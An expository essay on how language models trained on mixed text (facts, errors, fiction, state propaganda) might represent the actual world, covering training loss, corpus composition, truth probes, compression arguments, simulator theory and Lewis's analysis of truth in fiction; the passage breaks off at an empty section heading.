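# Fiction, Falsehood and Disagreement in Training Text: Which World a Language Model Represents

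## What a text predictor learns from, and the question of which world it models

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. During training, the network receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. A model trained this way is a text predictor, even if its developers later adapt it for other uses.

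The idea of predicting text goes back at least to Claude Shannon's work on communication in 1948. Early language models, as *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) describes them, counted how often one word followed another in a collection of writing, for example how often "me" followed "Call", and turned the counts into probabilities. Unlike these models, neural networks can handle word sequences that never occurred in the data and take account of very long stretches of preceding text. The long context matters here because it can give a predictor clues about what kind of document it is dealing with.

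Training text contains facts, but also novels, propaganda, honest mistakes, and statements that were true when written but no longer are. A good predictor has to predict all of it, which leaves open whether it represents the actual world, the many worlds that texts describe, the people who write them, or just habits of speech. Anyone who hopes to build a lie detector for language models, or who trusts a model's output because the model "knows" the facts, has already assumed some answer to this question.

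### Four documents about Australia

The sentence "The capital of Australia is ___" could end with Canberra in an encyclopaedia, Sydney in a mistaken forum post, Perth in an alternate-history novel, or Melbourne in a newspaper from 1920. Melbourne was the seat of the federal government until 1927.

The usual score for a text predictor is the cross-entropy loss. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm and flip the sign; then average over all N tokens:

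$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, so confident misses are expensive. Here is what three predictors would pay on the four documents, if we treat each city as a single token and ignore all other cities:

| Document | Next word | Loss with 0.97 on Canberra every time | Loss with 0.25 on each city | Loss with 0.97 on the city that fits the document |
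|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | Canberra | 0.03 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Forum post | Sydney | 4.61 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Novel | Perth | 4.61 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| 1920 newspaper | Melbourne | 4.61 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 3.46 | 1.39 | 0.03 |

The predictor that always gives the present-day capital, Canberra, does worst. Even the one that spreads its probability evenly across the four cities, with no knowledge of geography, does better. Real text names Canberra far more often than Perth, so four equally common documents make an unfair test. Suppose instead that 97 documents in every 100 name Canberra and one names each of the other cities. The always-Canberra predictor now has an average loss of 0.17, while the one that fits its answer to the document still averages 0.03. The loss formula contains no facts about Australia and rewards only the right continuation of each document, which is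 the true continuation only when the document is accurate.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call the resulting errors *imitative falsehoods*, meaning false answers that have high likelihood on the training text, so that the training objective favours them. They distinguish these from errors of plain incompetence. When asked for 1241 × 123, the early language model GPT-3 produced 14812 (the product is 152,643), and a better predictor of the same text would presumably do better. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. Better prediction might make this second kind of error more likely. On their 817 questions, the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, which is consistent with this explanation. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because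 Lin and colleagues built part of the question set by discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, and some of the remaining failures may come from odd wording.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argued more broadly in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that the statistical methods behind language models are poorly suited to distinguishing correct from incorrect information. That claim is stronger than the training loss alone supports. The loss doesn't reward truth as such, but a predictor might still need to represent the truth to predict well. For example, encyclopaedias, atlases and airline timetables agree about Canberra because they all reflect the same fact about Australia.

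### Base models and assistants

GPT-3 was a *base model*, a text predictor with no further training as an assistant. The chatbots that most people use have gone through *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant with a fairly steady character. In the Australia example, a good base model given the opening of the mistaken forum post should continue in the same style, and should name Sydney as the capital if the clues are strong enough. An assistant that is simply asked for the capital should answer Canberra.

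Most developers keep their training recipes private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one in full. Base training had three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. In post-training, the model learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and then to raise its score on tasks, many of which a program can check. For the larger of the two models, the whole process took 56 days, about 47 of them for base training. So most of what such a model learns about Australia comes from predicting other people's text.

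The boundary is less sharp than the two terms suggest. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the middle stage of base training to prepare the model for later training. A researcher who studies a recent base model as a pure text predictor may therefore be studying a model that has already had some training as an assistant.

### What the text contains

The four documents are less contrived than they look. The general text used to train Olmo 3 came to 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% were web pages, 13.6% academic documents and 6.9% computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. Copies of encyclopaedia articles also appear elsewhere on the web, so the true share is somewhat higher, but text like the encyclopaedia article in the example is still a small part of the total.

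In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%. Knowledge articles, meaning neutral writing on a moderated platform or from a reputable source, made up 3.6%, and creative writing made up 1.9%, slightly less than spam and advertising. These categories describe form, which doesn't determine whether a text is true, and nobody has a comparable breakdown by truth.

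Developers filter web text before training on it, which changes the proportions of different kinds of writing. Wettig and colleagues worked out what two popular quality filters would do to the same corpus. One, which selects for educational value, raised knowledge articles to 15.2% and cut creative writing to 1.3%. The other raised creative writing to 5.4% and comment sections to 12.4%. Neither filter checks facts, and neither does the one Ettinger and colleagues used, which scores a page by its resemblance to chatbot conversations and to plain-language explanations written for curious readers. A fluent, friendly page that wrongly explains why Sydney is Australia's capital could score well.

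Fiction makes up a larger share of books than of web text. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner examined a collection of books that Meta had used to train LLaMA, its first widely used language model. According to his article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the collection had roughly 190,000 entries, of which more than 170,000 were identifiable, and about a third of those were fiction. That share applies to the titles, not to all of LLaMA's training text, most of which came from the web. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) still puts LLaMA's books at 177 gigabytes. Roland and So point out that even the first GPT model learned from a collection of some seven thousand novels, with no encyclopaedia.

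Even Wikipedia contains honest errors. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a language model to search for other passages that contradicted them. The software flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23. The resulting rate of about 3.3% (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%) is a lower bound, because the search can miss contradictions. In one case, an article dates François de Bourbon-Montpensier's receipt of a title to 1515, while a table elsewhere dates the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth. Many of the contradictions are similar small slips over numbers and dates. Others come from differing definitions, so neither passage is necessarily wrong. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) lists misinformation among the kinds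 of content from the wider web that survive conventional filtering.

Propaganda is scarce in English web text but much more common in some other languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched widely used web corpora for pages from state media, which never made up more than about 0.6% of the total in English but made up 17.8% in Uyghur. State media here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and a little under three-fifths of the Uyghur state media pages came from outlets under state control. In English, that share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, with much of the recent jump due to independent publishers starting to block web crawlers. The corpora also contain open disagreement, such as the opposite positions that Russian and Ukrainian state outlets take on Crimea.

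A source label would help a predictor here, but it is often missing. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of an open training corpus with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other sites, whose addresses don't show who first wrote the words.

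Training texts also differ in age. The web pages in Olmo 3's corpus run to the end of December 2024, while its copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023. Any office that changed hands in between has one holder in the encyclopaedia and another in the news, and the model is trained on both. This is the Melbourne problem on a shorter timescale, and it never goes away, because facts keep changing after the text about them is written.

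### Latent variables and linear probes

The predictor in the last column of the table did well because it fitted its answer to the document. But writers seldom state the date, the genre or how well they know geography. These are *latent variables*, which nobody observes directly but which help explain the text.

Suppose that the lines before the blank mention Prime Minister Hughes and a price in shillings. Suppose also that these clues leave an 80% chance that the text is the 1920 newspaper and a 20% chance that it is a modern encyclopaedia. If the newspaper would continue with Melbourne 97% of the time and the encyclopaedia 1% of the time, the best probability for Melbourne is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. In general, writing z for the latent variable,

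$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{next} \mid z, \text{text})$$

An ideal predictor behaves as if it computed this sum. The formula leaves open whether a trained network does something similar, such as representing the date or the genre internally. It also leaves open which latent variables are worth tracking. For instance, how much a predictor gains from inferring a writer's reliability depends on how the errors are distributed. The actual capital of Australia could also be a latent variable, since documents contain only statements of the fact.

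Researchers use *linear probes* to look for such variables inside a model. Each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on many statements known to be true or false ("The capital of France is Paris", "The capital of France is Lyon") and records the activations at the end of each. The researcher then fits one weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe also correctly sorts statements that weren't used to fit it, its weights define a *truth direction*, a line in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

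The probe is deliberately simple. A weighted sum can't do much reasoning of its own, so when the probe succeeds, it is mostly because of what the model's activations already contain. But success shows only that the information is there in an accessible form, not that the model uses it. The information may not even be about truth. True statements about capitals are mostly also the ones people repeat most, so a probe that detected what people usually say would score nearly as well. Telling the two apart requires cases like Sydney, where a popular answer is false, or the novel, where a false answer is correct within the story.

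The loss can't decide the matter either, since two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same score whatever goes on inside them. That leaves four candidate answers to the question of what a good text predictor represents, and a real model may well mix them:

- The model represents the actual world, in which Canberra is the capital, and predicts the other three documents as departures from it.
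- The model represents whatever world each text narrates, so that Perth is the capital during the novel in just the sense in which Canberra is the capital during the encyclopaedia article.
- The model represents writers and their beliefs, among them a forum user who thinks that the capital is Sydney and a journalist in 1920 who has good grounds for Melbourne.
- The model represents only what people tend to say in which settings, and nothing further inside it corresponds to a capital city.

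## The case for one model of the actual world

The best-known argument that text predictors model the actual world comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was then its chief scientist. In a 2023 interview, he disputed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a model that learns to predict human text could only ever match human performance. Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to that token. He acknowledged that such a model learns statistics, but said that to compress them it has to capture what in the world produces them.

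To "compress" a text here means to store it in fewer bits without losing any of it. A coding program can do this with a text predictor, using about −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the predictor gave probability p. The average number of bits per token is the predictor's cross-entropy loss in bits, so a better predictor compresses the text more.

A toy example shows why compression might lead to a model of the world. Suppose that a corpus gives the straight-line distance between every pair of 1,000 towns, to the nearest kilometre. Listing all 499,500 distances at 12 bits each takes about 6 million bits. A map needs only two coordinates per town, which takes 32,000 bits at 16 bits per coordinate, plus a short formula for computing distances. A predictor with the map could also work out any distances that the corpus left out. The corpus contains no map, but a map is the shortest way to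 describe the distances because they came from the positions of real towns.

Sutskever's "reality" includes people, since he went on to say that next-token prediction could reveal their thoughts, feelings and ideas. So the argument supports a model of writers as much as a model of what they write about, and it doesn't settle how the two would fit together. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described text as a projection of the world. Talking again to Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, in November 2025, he spoke of "the whole world as projected by people onto text", and people can distort what they project. Sutskever had also been careful about the word "understanding". In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), just after describing a model that guesses the culprit on a detective novel's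 last page, he called understanding a nebulous concept and pointed out that prediction is much easier to measure.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against the idea, also raised by Patel, that human text can't teach a model to do more than its writers could. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can pick 1,009 and 1,013 and multiply them. A model predicting the page gets 1,022,117 before the primes and has to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't manage this for primes of any significant size, so the example shows only that predicting a text can require more ability than its writer had.

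Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day, which bear more directly on the actual world. A chemist reads the result off an instrument, and a journalist waits for the votes to be counted. The predictor has only the preceding text, so beyond a certain point it has to get better at chemistry or politics to lower its loss on the tokens that report the result.

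The same post distinguishes predicting an error from making one. An actress who knows you well can guess which mistakes you will make and play them on stage, without being as error-prone as you are. Likewise, a predictor could give Sydney a probability of 0.97 in the mistaken forum post and still represent Canberra as the capital. The one-world view needs this distinction, because otherwise every well-predicted falsehood would be evidence against it.

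All of this concerns what would lower the loss. One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that one can infer very little about what a given system will do from what its loss function favours in principle. That seems right, since a network that can't factor large numbers can spread its probability over plausible primes, and the resulting loss is tiny when averaged over the whole corpus. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitating humans caps a model at human level.

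A more recent defence compares models with brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that if a language model is a predictor of tokens, then people, described at the same level, are predictors of their next piece of sense data. Few would conclude from this that people have no idea of the world behind their senses. But the comparison doesn't address the fact that writers invent alternate histories and pass on rumours, so text can mislead in more ways than eyesight can.

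### How one world could explain mixed text

One argument for the one-world view is that atlases and airline timetables agree about Canberra because both are based on the same real city. A model that represents a fact about Canberra once can use it for both kinds of text.

Scattered errors have no such common cause. If 1% of the distances between the 1,000 towns are misprints, each replaced by a random number, no rule generates them. An exact description therefore has to list them, at about 19 bits to say which distance is wrong and 12 bits for the wrong number. The 4,995 misprints take about 155,000 bits, which brings the map and the list together to 187,000 bits, still a small fraction of 6 million. A predictor can do without the list, with an occasional miss, by giving most of the probability to the distance that follows from the map and spreading the rest over other numbers.

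Fiction is also compatible with a single model, because novelists borrow most of their facts from the actual world. In the alternate-history novel with Perth as the capital, Perth is presumably still on the west coast, and things still fall when dropped. Readers likewise assume that a fictional world matches the actual one except where the story departs from it, which literary theorists call the principle of minimal departure. If a novelist moves one of the 1,000 towns, 999 distances change, but correcting the map takes only about 42 bits, 10 to name the town and 32 for its new coordinates. A hundred such novels add 4,200 bits to one shared map, whereas a hundred separate maps would take 3.2 million. Liars also keep most facts unchanged, because an alibi with the wrong street names is unconvincing.

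In symbols, let w be the actual world and let dᵢ be the ways in which document i departs from it, whether by mistake, invention or deceit. The probability of the D documents in the corpus is then

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_D) = \sum_w P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{D} \sum_{d_i} P(d_i)\, P(x_i \mid w, d_i)$$

Because w is outside the product, every document, even a false one, is evidence about the same world. If each text had its own world, a separate wᵢ would be inside the product. That version would waste much of the evidence unless the model also learned what most of the worlds have in common, and then the two views would be hard to tell apart by their predictions.

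### The "babel" objection

Critics reply that training text is full of unreliable and contradictory opinions, many of them false, unlike a table of distances with a few misprints. Learning to imitate any of these opinions convincingly might produce a good model of the nonsense on the internet but a poor model of the world.

Defenders answer that a lot of text, such as log files, research papers and industry reports, describes the actual world, and that a model can't predict this text well without learning something about what it describes. They add that fiction is often recognisable from its style or presentation, so a model needn't confuse it with fact.

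The point about reports is the better of the two. Academic documents alone made up nearly 14% of Olmo 3's general training text. People with contradictory opinions also agree about a lot. Those who disagree about which country Crimea belongs to, for example, agree that it is a peninsula in the Black Sea and that Sevastopol is on its coast. But that agreement doesn't help a predictor with the disputed claim, so the objection still holds for such claims.

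Style is a good cue for identifying stories about dragons, but a weaker one for identifying falsehoods that somebody believes or wants others to believe. A forum user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may write just like one who knows it is Canberra. State-scripted Chinese text also mostly lacks a source label, so a predictor that treated anything resembling news as accurate would treat much of this text as accurate too.

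### What the argument assumes

One assumption of the argument is that the text rarely departs from the actual world, but the argument can hold even with many scattered errors. If half of the distances between towns were random misprints, an encoding of the corpus would need the map, 500,000 bits to mark each distance as right or wrong, and 3 million bits for the wrong numbers, at 12 bits each. The total would be about 3.5 million bits, well below the 6 million needed for the plain list. The argument does require enough correct statements about each particular fact, or about other facts connected with it. Each town has 999 distances to fix its position on the map. But the year in which a minor French nobleman received his title may appear in only two places on Wikipedia, and if the two disagree and little else depends on the answer, compression gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

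A bigger problem is that real errors aren't independent. People who get the capital of Australia wrong tend to say Sydney, not a random city, and some of them heard it from each other. Suppose a popular atlas puts a town in the wrong place, and 40% of documents follow the atlas. To predict all the documents, a model needs both positions. It can store the true one and record the atlas's as an exception, or store the atlas's and record the true one as an exception. Both descriptions are the same length, and neither indicates which position is the actual one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small models, the largest of which partly filtered out random errors but mostly not consistent ones. The experiments didn't confirm that compression was the reason.

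The one-world view explains reasonably well why a model would favour a town's true position over a false one. A false position will conflict with railway timetables, weather reports and hikers' blogs, and each conflict needs a separate correction, so the false map takes longer to describe. The argument is weaker for claims that are connected to little else. A made-up quotation from a dead politician, for example, may conflict with nothing else in the training text.

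Then there is the assumption that training finds the shortest description. The length of a description has two parts, the bits needed for the model M and the bits needed for the data D once one has the model:

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

The training loss measures only the second part. Developers choose the number of parameters in advance, and the loss includes no penalty for using them in a complicated way. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2025) restates the old result that a learner can reach a low training error and still generalise poorly. There are still reasons to expect some preference for simple solutions. On text the network hasn't seen, memorised details help only if they recur, while a general rule helps wherever it applies. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that deep networks tend towards simple fits even without explicit penalties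 on complexity, and that this tendency is stronger in bigger networks.

But a preference for simple solutions doesn't guarantee the simplest one, and a solution with a short description may still be hard for a network to learn. The network might learn many local rules of thumb more easily than a single model of the world. Sutskever himself later said, in the 2025 interview with Patel, that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its training data, and that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. This gives some reason to doubt that they have found the shortest description of their training text, since models that had done so should generalise better.

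### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The idea about simple fits was part of a larger claim, that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality, as if pictures and sentences were shadows of the same objects in Plato's cave. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in an image model and of each caption in a language model, and measured how far the two sets overlapped. Better language models agreed more with image models, although the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Tests in 2026 weakened the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some standard measures give wider and deeper networks higher similarity scores even when their contents are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the evidence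 that the overall layouts converge largely disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million items instead of about a thousand, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between pairs of language models or pairs of image models fell far less on the larger collections, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop. On this evidence, image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

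We can't learn much about false text from any of this work, since captions on Wikipedia mostly describe their pictures accurately. Huh and colleagues exclude the problem from their mathematical argument for convergence by assuming an idealised world in which each event produces exactly one observation and no two events produce the same one. In real text, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may come from a mistaken poster, a novelist or a liar, so a reader can't infer a single cause from the sentence.

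Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that better measurements of similarity wouldn't solve. If a state in a brain or a network responds to dogs, and also to horses in bad light, correlation alone can't establish whether it stands for dogs or for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state. For the one-world view to hold, then, a model would have to both record Canberra as the capital and start from that record when it predicts the novel and the forum post.

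## The case for many narrated worlds

A predictor might handle the novel without starting from Canberra. Suppose it has learned rules for how different kinds of situation unfold, such as how ministers talk to journalists or what happens to a government that loses a vote. It would then use these rules for every document and take the facts from the text, applying the rules to Perth when a page puts parliament there and to Canberra when it reads an encyclopaedia article.

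The main reason to believe this is that language models do well with openings that nobody has written before. When a current model writes a story about a lighthouse keeper on a moon of Jupiter who faces a tax audit, the auditors will want receipts and the lamp will need power. No training document narrates that world, so the model must be assembling it from more general knowledge.

In symbols, let g stand for the general rules and wᵢ for the world that document i narrates. The probability of the D documents in the corpus is then

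$$P(x_1, \dots, x_D) = \sum_g P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{D} \sum_{w_i} P(w_i \mid g)\, P(x_i \mid w_i, g)$$

In the one-world formula, the actual world was outside the product, so every document was evidence about it. Here only the rules are outside the product, so a novel about Perth can help a model predict an article about Canberra only through what the model learns from it about governments and cities in general.

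### Simulators and simulacra

People who work on AI alignment often state this view using two terms that became popular in 2022. The *simulator* is the trained model, a fixed rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The *simulacra* are whatever appears in the text, such as a detective, a storm or a helpful assistant, when a program repeatedly applies the rule, samples a token and adds it to the end. The comparison is with physics, where the same laws govern a thief and a thunderstorm, and nobody attributes the thief's plans to the laws. Likewise, a model can produce a scene in which two characters want opposite things without having either one's goals.

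This is why proponents think it a mistake to ask what the model knows. In their view, the model is like the laws of physics, and its simulacra are like students taking an exam. The same laws govern a student who passes and one who fails, but only the students know or don't know the material. Similarly, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital after one prompt and Canberra after another has produced two simulacra, one misinformed and one not. This view is useful in practice because it treats a wrong answer as the result of one prompt, and a different prompt may do better.

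But the analogy fails because the knowledge is stored in different places. A student's knowledge of geography is in the student's brain, which is part of the physical situation and not of the laws. A prompt such as "What follows is a lecture by a distinguished geographer" contains no geography, so if the lecture names Canberra, the name must have come from the model's parameters. Proponents concede that rules and situations play different roles in a language model than in physics. So it still makes sense to ask what the parameters contain, and whether they record a fact about Australia or only what geographers tend to say.

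Defenders of the word "simulator" mean that the model is a rule for changing text step by step. The word can also be misread as the stronger claim that the model contains a miniature Earth and runs it forward. A page of text leaves most of a situation open, and Reynolds and McDonell (2021) build on this in *Multiversal views on language models*, which describes GPT-3 as a generator of multiverses. If you run it several times from one opening and continue each result in several ways, you get a tree of stories. Some branches differ because the same situation can develop in more than one way, which Reynolds and McDonell call *dynamic multiplicity*. For example, a hero may or may not escape from a trap. Other branches differ because the text hasn't settled what the situation is, which they call *interpretational multiplicity*. For example, a mysterious mentor could be good or evil. A prompt therefore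 picks out a set of worlds, each with many futures.

Suppose the opening leaves a 30% chance that the mentor is evil. An evil mentor locks the hero in the library 60% of the time, and a good one does so 5% of the time. The chance that the mentor locks the hero in during the next scene is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.215. If the program samples that scene, the chance that the mentor is evil rises to 0.18/0.215, about 84%. There was no fact beforehand about whether the mentor was evil. The program sampled the scene at random, and later text has to be consistent with it.

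Reynolds and McDonell were designing a writing tool, which they tried out on five users, and they didn't examine GPT-3's internals. A model that had learned only the surface patterns of stories would also produce a branching tree. The test is whether the branches are coherent, and that depends largely on how the model fills in what a story leaves out.

### What is true in a story

Philosophers have also studied how readers fill in a story. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is false as history but would be correct in a quiz, because people take it as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) examines what makes a sentence with that prefix true. More is true in a story than its text states, since Holmes surely has a liver, though no story mentions it. But we can't add every actual truth to the text and see what follows, because one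 of those truths, that no such detective ever lived in Baker Street, contradicts the stories (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fiction*, 2019).

Lewis's answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A storyteller pretends to report known facts. So consider the worlds in which somebody tells the same story, word for word, and really is reporting known facts. These worlds disagree about everything that the story leaves out, and Lewis's first analysis gives priority to those most like ours:

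- *Analysis 1.* A sentence φ is true in a story if some world where a teller reports the story as known fact and φ holds differs less from the actual world than does any world where a teller reports it as known fact and φ fails.

By this test, Holmes has a liver, because a world where he lacked one would differ needlessly from ours in human anatomy. Whether his liver is average in size remains open, because worlds where it is and worlds where it isn't are equally close to ours.

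But the analysis counts too many real-world facts as true in fiction. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then he also had them in the Holmes stories. "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" raises a more serious problem. Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a bell rope, and many readers take the snake to be a Russell's viper. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) recounts that this species isn't a constrictor and couldn't have climbed the rope, so under Analysis 1 Holmes seems to have bungled the case. Lewis noted that the story never quite says Holmes was right, but few readers would accept that defence.

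The second analysis therefore starts from what the author's community openly believed. A belief is open, or "overt" in Lewis's term, if nearly everyone in the community holds it, nearly everyone thinks that the others hold it, and so on.

- *Analysis 2.* Take every world w in which all the overt beliefs of the author's community are true. A sentence φ is true in the story if it passes the test of Analysis 1 with each such w in place of the actual world.

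If the beliefs of Conan Doyle's readers determine what is true in his stories, then Holmes was right about the snake after all, because those readers knew of nothing to stop it from climbing. The stories leave open the exact number of Napoleon's hairs, because nobody had an opinion about it. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that God then exists in every Victorian novel that takes no position on the matter, because Victorian England was openly theistic.

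Analysis 2 suits a text predictor better. Most text about "The Speckled Band" presumably comes from people who think Holmes solved the case, and a model that corrected his error about the snake would predict that text less well.

Some stories contradict themselves. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another, and no possible world fits both. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, came to favour dividing such a fiction into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. On this view, it is true that Watson was hit in the shoulder and true that he was hit in the leg, but not that he was hit in both. A predictor would behave similarly if it gave each place half the probability and then kept to whichever one it sampled.

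Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, argue that every meaningful question about a work of fiction has a factual answer, even how many hairs are on Holmes's head. A predictor's probabilities can't settle whether they are right, since an even spread over hair counts could reflect either an unknown fact or the absence of one.

### Minimal departure

In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan explains that "the principle of minimal departure" is her name for Lewis's proposal. The one-world view also relies on this principle.

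One of her examples is Charles Bovary, the country doctor in Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. The novel never says how many legs he has, but readers assume he has two. In Lewis's terms, the text fits a world in which Charles has two legs, and also one in which he lost a leg as a boy and nobody ever mentions it. The second world is further from ours because it requires both an accident and an unlikely silence about it. A text predictor has to make the same assumption as readers to get plurals right. After "Charles pulled on his", it should give far more probability to "boots" than to "boot". Hippolyte, a stable hand in the same novel, is an exception. Charles operates on his club foot, gangrene sets in, and another doctor amputates the leg. From then on, a good predictor should give much more probability to a mention of a wooden leg when Hippolyte walks past than when Charles does.

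The principle also applies to stranger stories. When Kafka's Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect, the reader in Ryan's account assumes he has six legs but doesn't infer that insects in general can talk.

Both views of language models can explain this. On the one-world view, the model has a record of the actual world and represents Hippolyte's leg as a departure from it. On the narrated-worlds view, the model builds each world from general rules, and most of these worlds contain gravity and two-legged doctors because writers borrow so much from the actual world. In the formula, P(wᵢ | g) is concentrated on worlds close to a single centre, w*. If we let g include w* and describe each wᵢ as w* plus departures dᵢ, we get the one-world formula again. The two views therefore describe nearly the same predictor when the departures are small.

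They differ more over defaults that don't come from the actual world. Lewis imagines a tale about a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire even if the tale never mentions it, because dragons in other tales do. Ryan calls the shared background of such stories a generic landscape, and finds a dispute about one in *Don Quixote*. An innkeeper asks Don Quixote for money, and he replies that he has never read of a knight who carried any. The innkeeper answers that the books leave money out because it is too obvious to mention. Ryan thinks Don Quixote may be right about the romances, whose landscape has no inns or purses, though he is wrong to expect the same of the inn he is in. A predictor that applied minimal departure strictly would expect money to appear in romances more often than it does.

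A defender of one world can rightly reply that dragon lore is a fact about what people write, and so about the actual world. But a model of that world would have to record literary habits alongside rivers and capitals, and would begin to resemble a model of what people say. There is also some evidence about what fiction contributes. Roland and So compared two versions of BERT, an early Google model that predicts hidden words, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels. They concluded that fiction mattered most for how a model generates characters.

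### What would make the actual world special?

In *Anselm and Actuality* (1970), Lewis argued that "actual" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and where. It refers to the speaker's world, just as "here" refers to the speaker's location. People in another possible world who call it actual are as correct as we are, so Lewis denied that being actual makes our world radically different from the others.

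One argument for this is that if actuality were an absolute property that only one world had, it would make sense to wonder whether ours was that world. *Might I have been non-actual?* reports Lewis's point that wondering this doesn't, or shouldn't, make sense. Bricker (2014), in *Absolute Actuality Plurality of Worlds*, describes a way to keep the absolute property without the doubt. We identify actuality by way of our own world, so we can't be wrong about having it, but other worlds may really lack the property we identify.

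Neither solution helps a text predictor much. People can pick out their own world because they are in it, whereas a model in training has only documents. A novel in which Perth is the national capital uses "really" and "in fact" about its own world, just as a newspaper does about ours. Ryan points out that fiction is mostly written as plain assertion, without the "if" and "would" that mark a hypothetical. A label such as "novel" helps when present, but it indicates what kind of document to expect. A predictor with no other information about the actual world would have no basis for treating the unlabelled documents as the true ones.

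The actual world could stand out statistically because unconnected documents agree about it and most stories borrow from it. Fans have written a lot of consistent text about Tolkien's Middle-earth, but that text derives from one author's work, and no airline timetable or court record depends on Middle-earth. A predictor would therefore likely do better if it represented the actual world in much more detail than the others and defaulted to it when a prompt doesn't indicate which world it describes.

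That central world may still differ from the actual one. It should be closer to the worlds of Lewis's Analysis 2, in which whatever everyone openly believes is true. If nearly all writers thought that vipers could climb ropes, vipers would climb ropes in the default world. Facts that no text reflects, like the number of Napoleon's hairs, would be missing. On the narrated-worlds view, "true" for a predictor means something like "true in the world of this document", and the shared default applies when no document is specified. The one-world view adds that the model keeps using its record of Canberra even while it predicts the novel. Its answers alone may not reveal this, which is one reason researchers also apply truth probes to fictional statements and examine a model's activations after a science-fiction story.

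### Tests on stories

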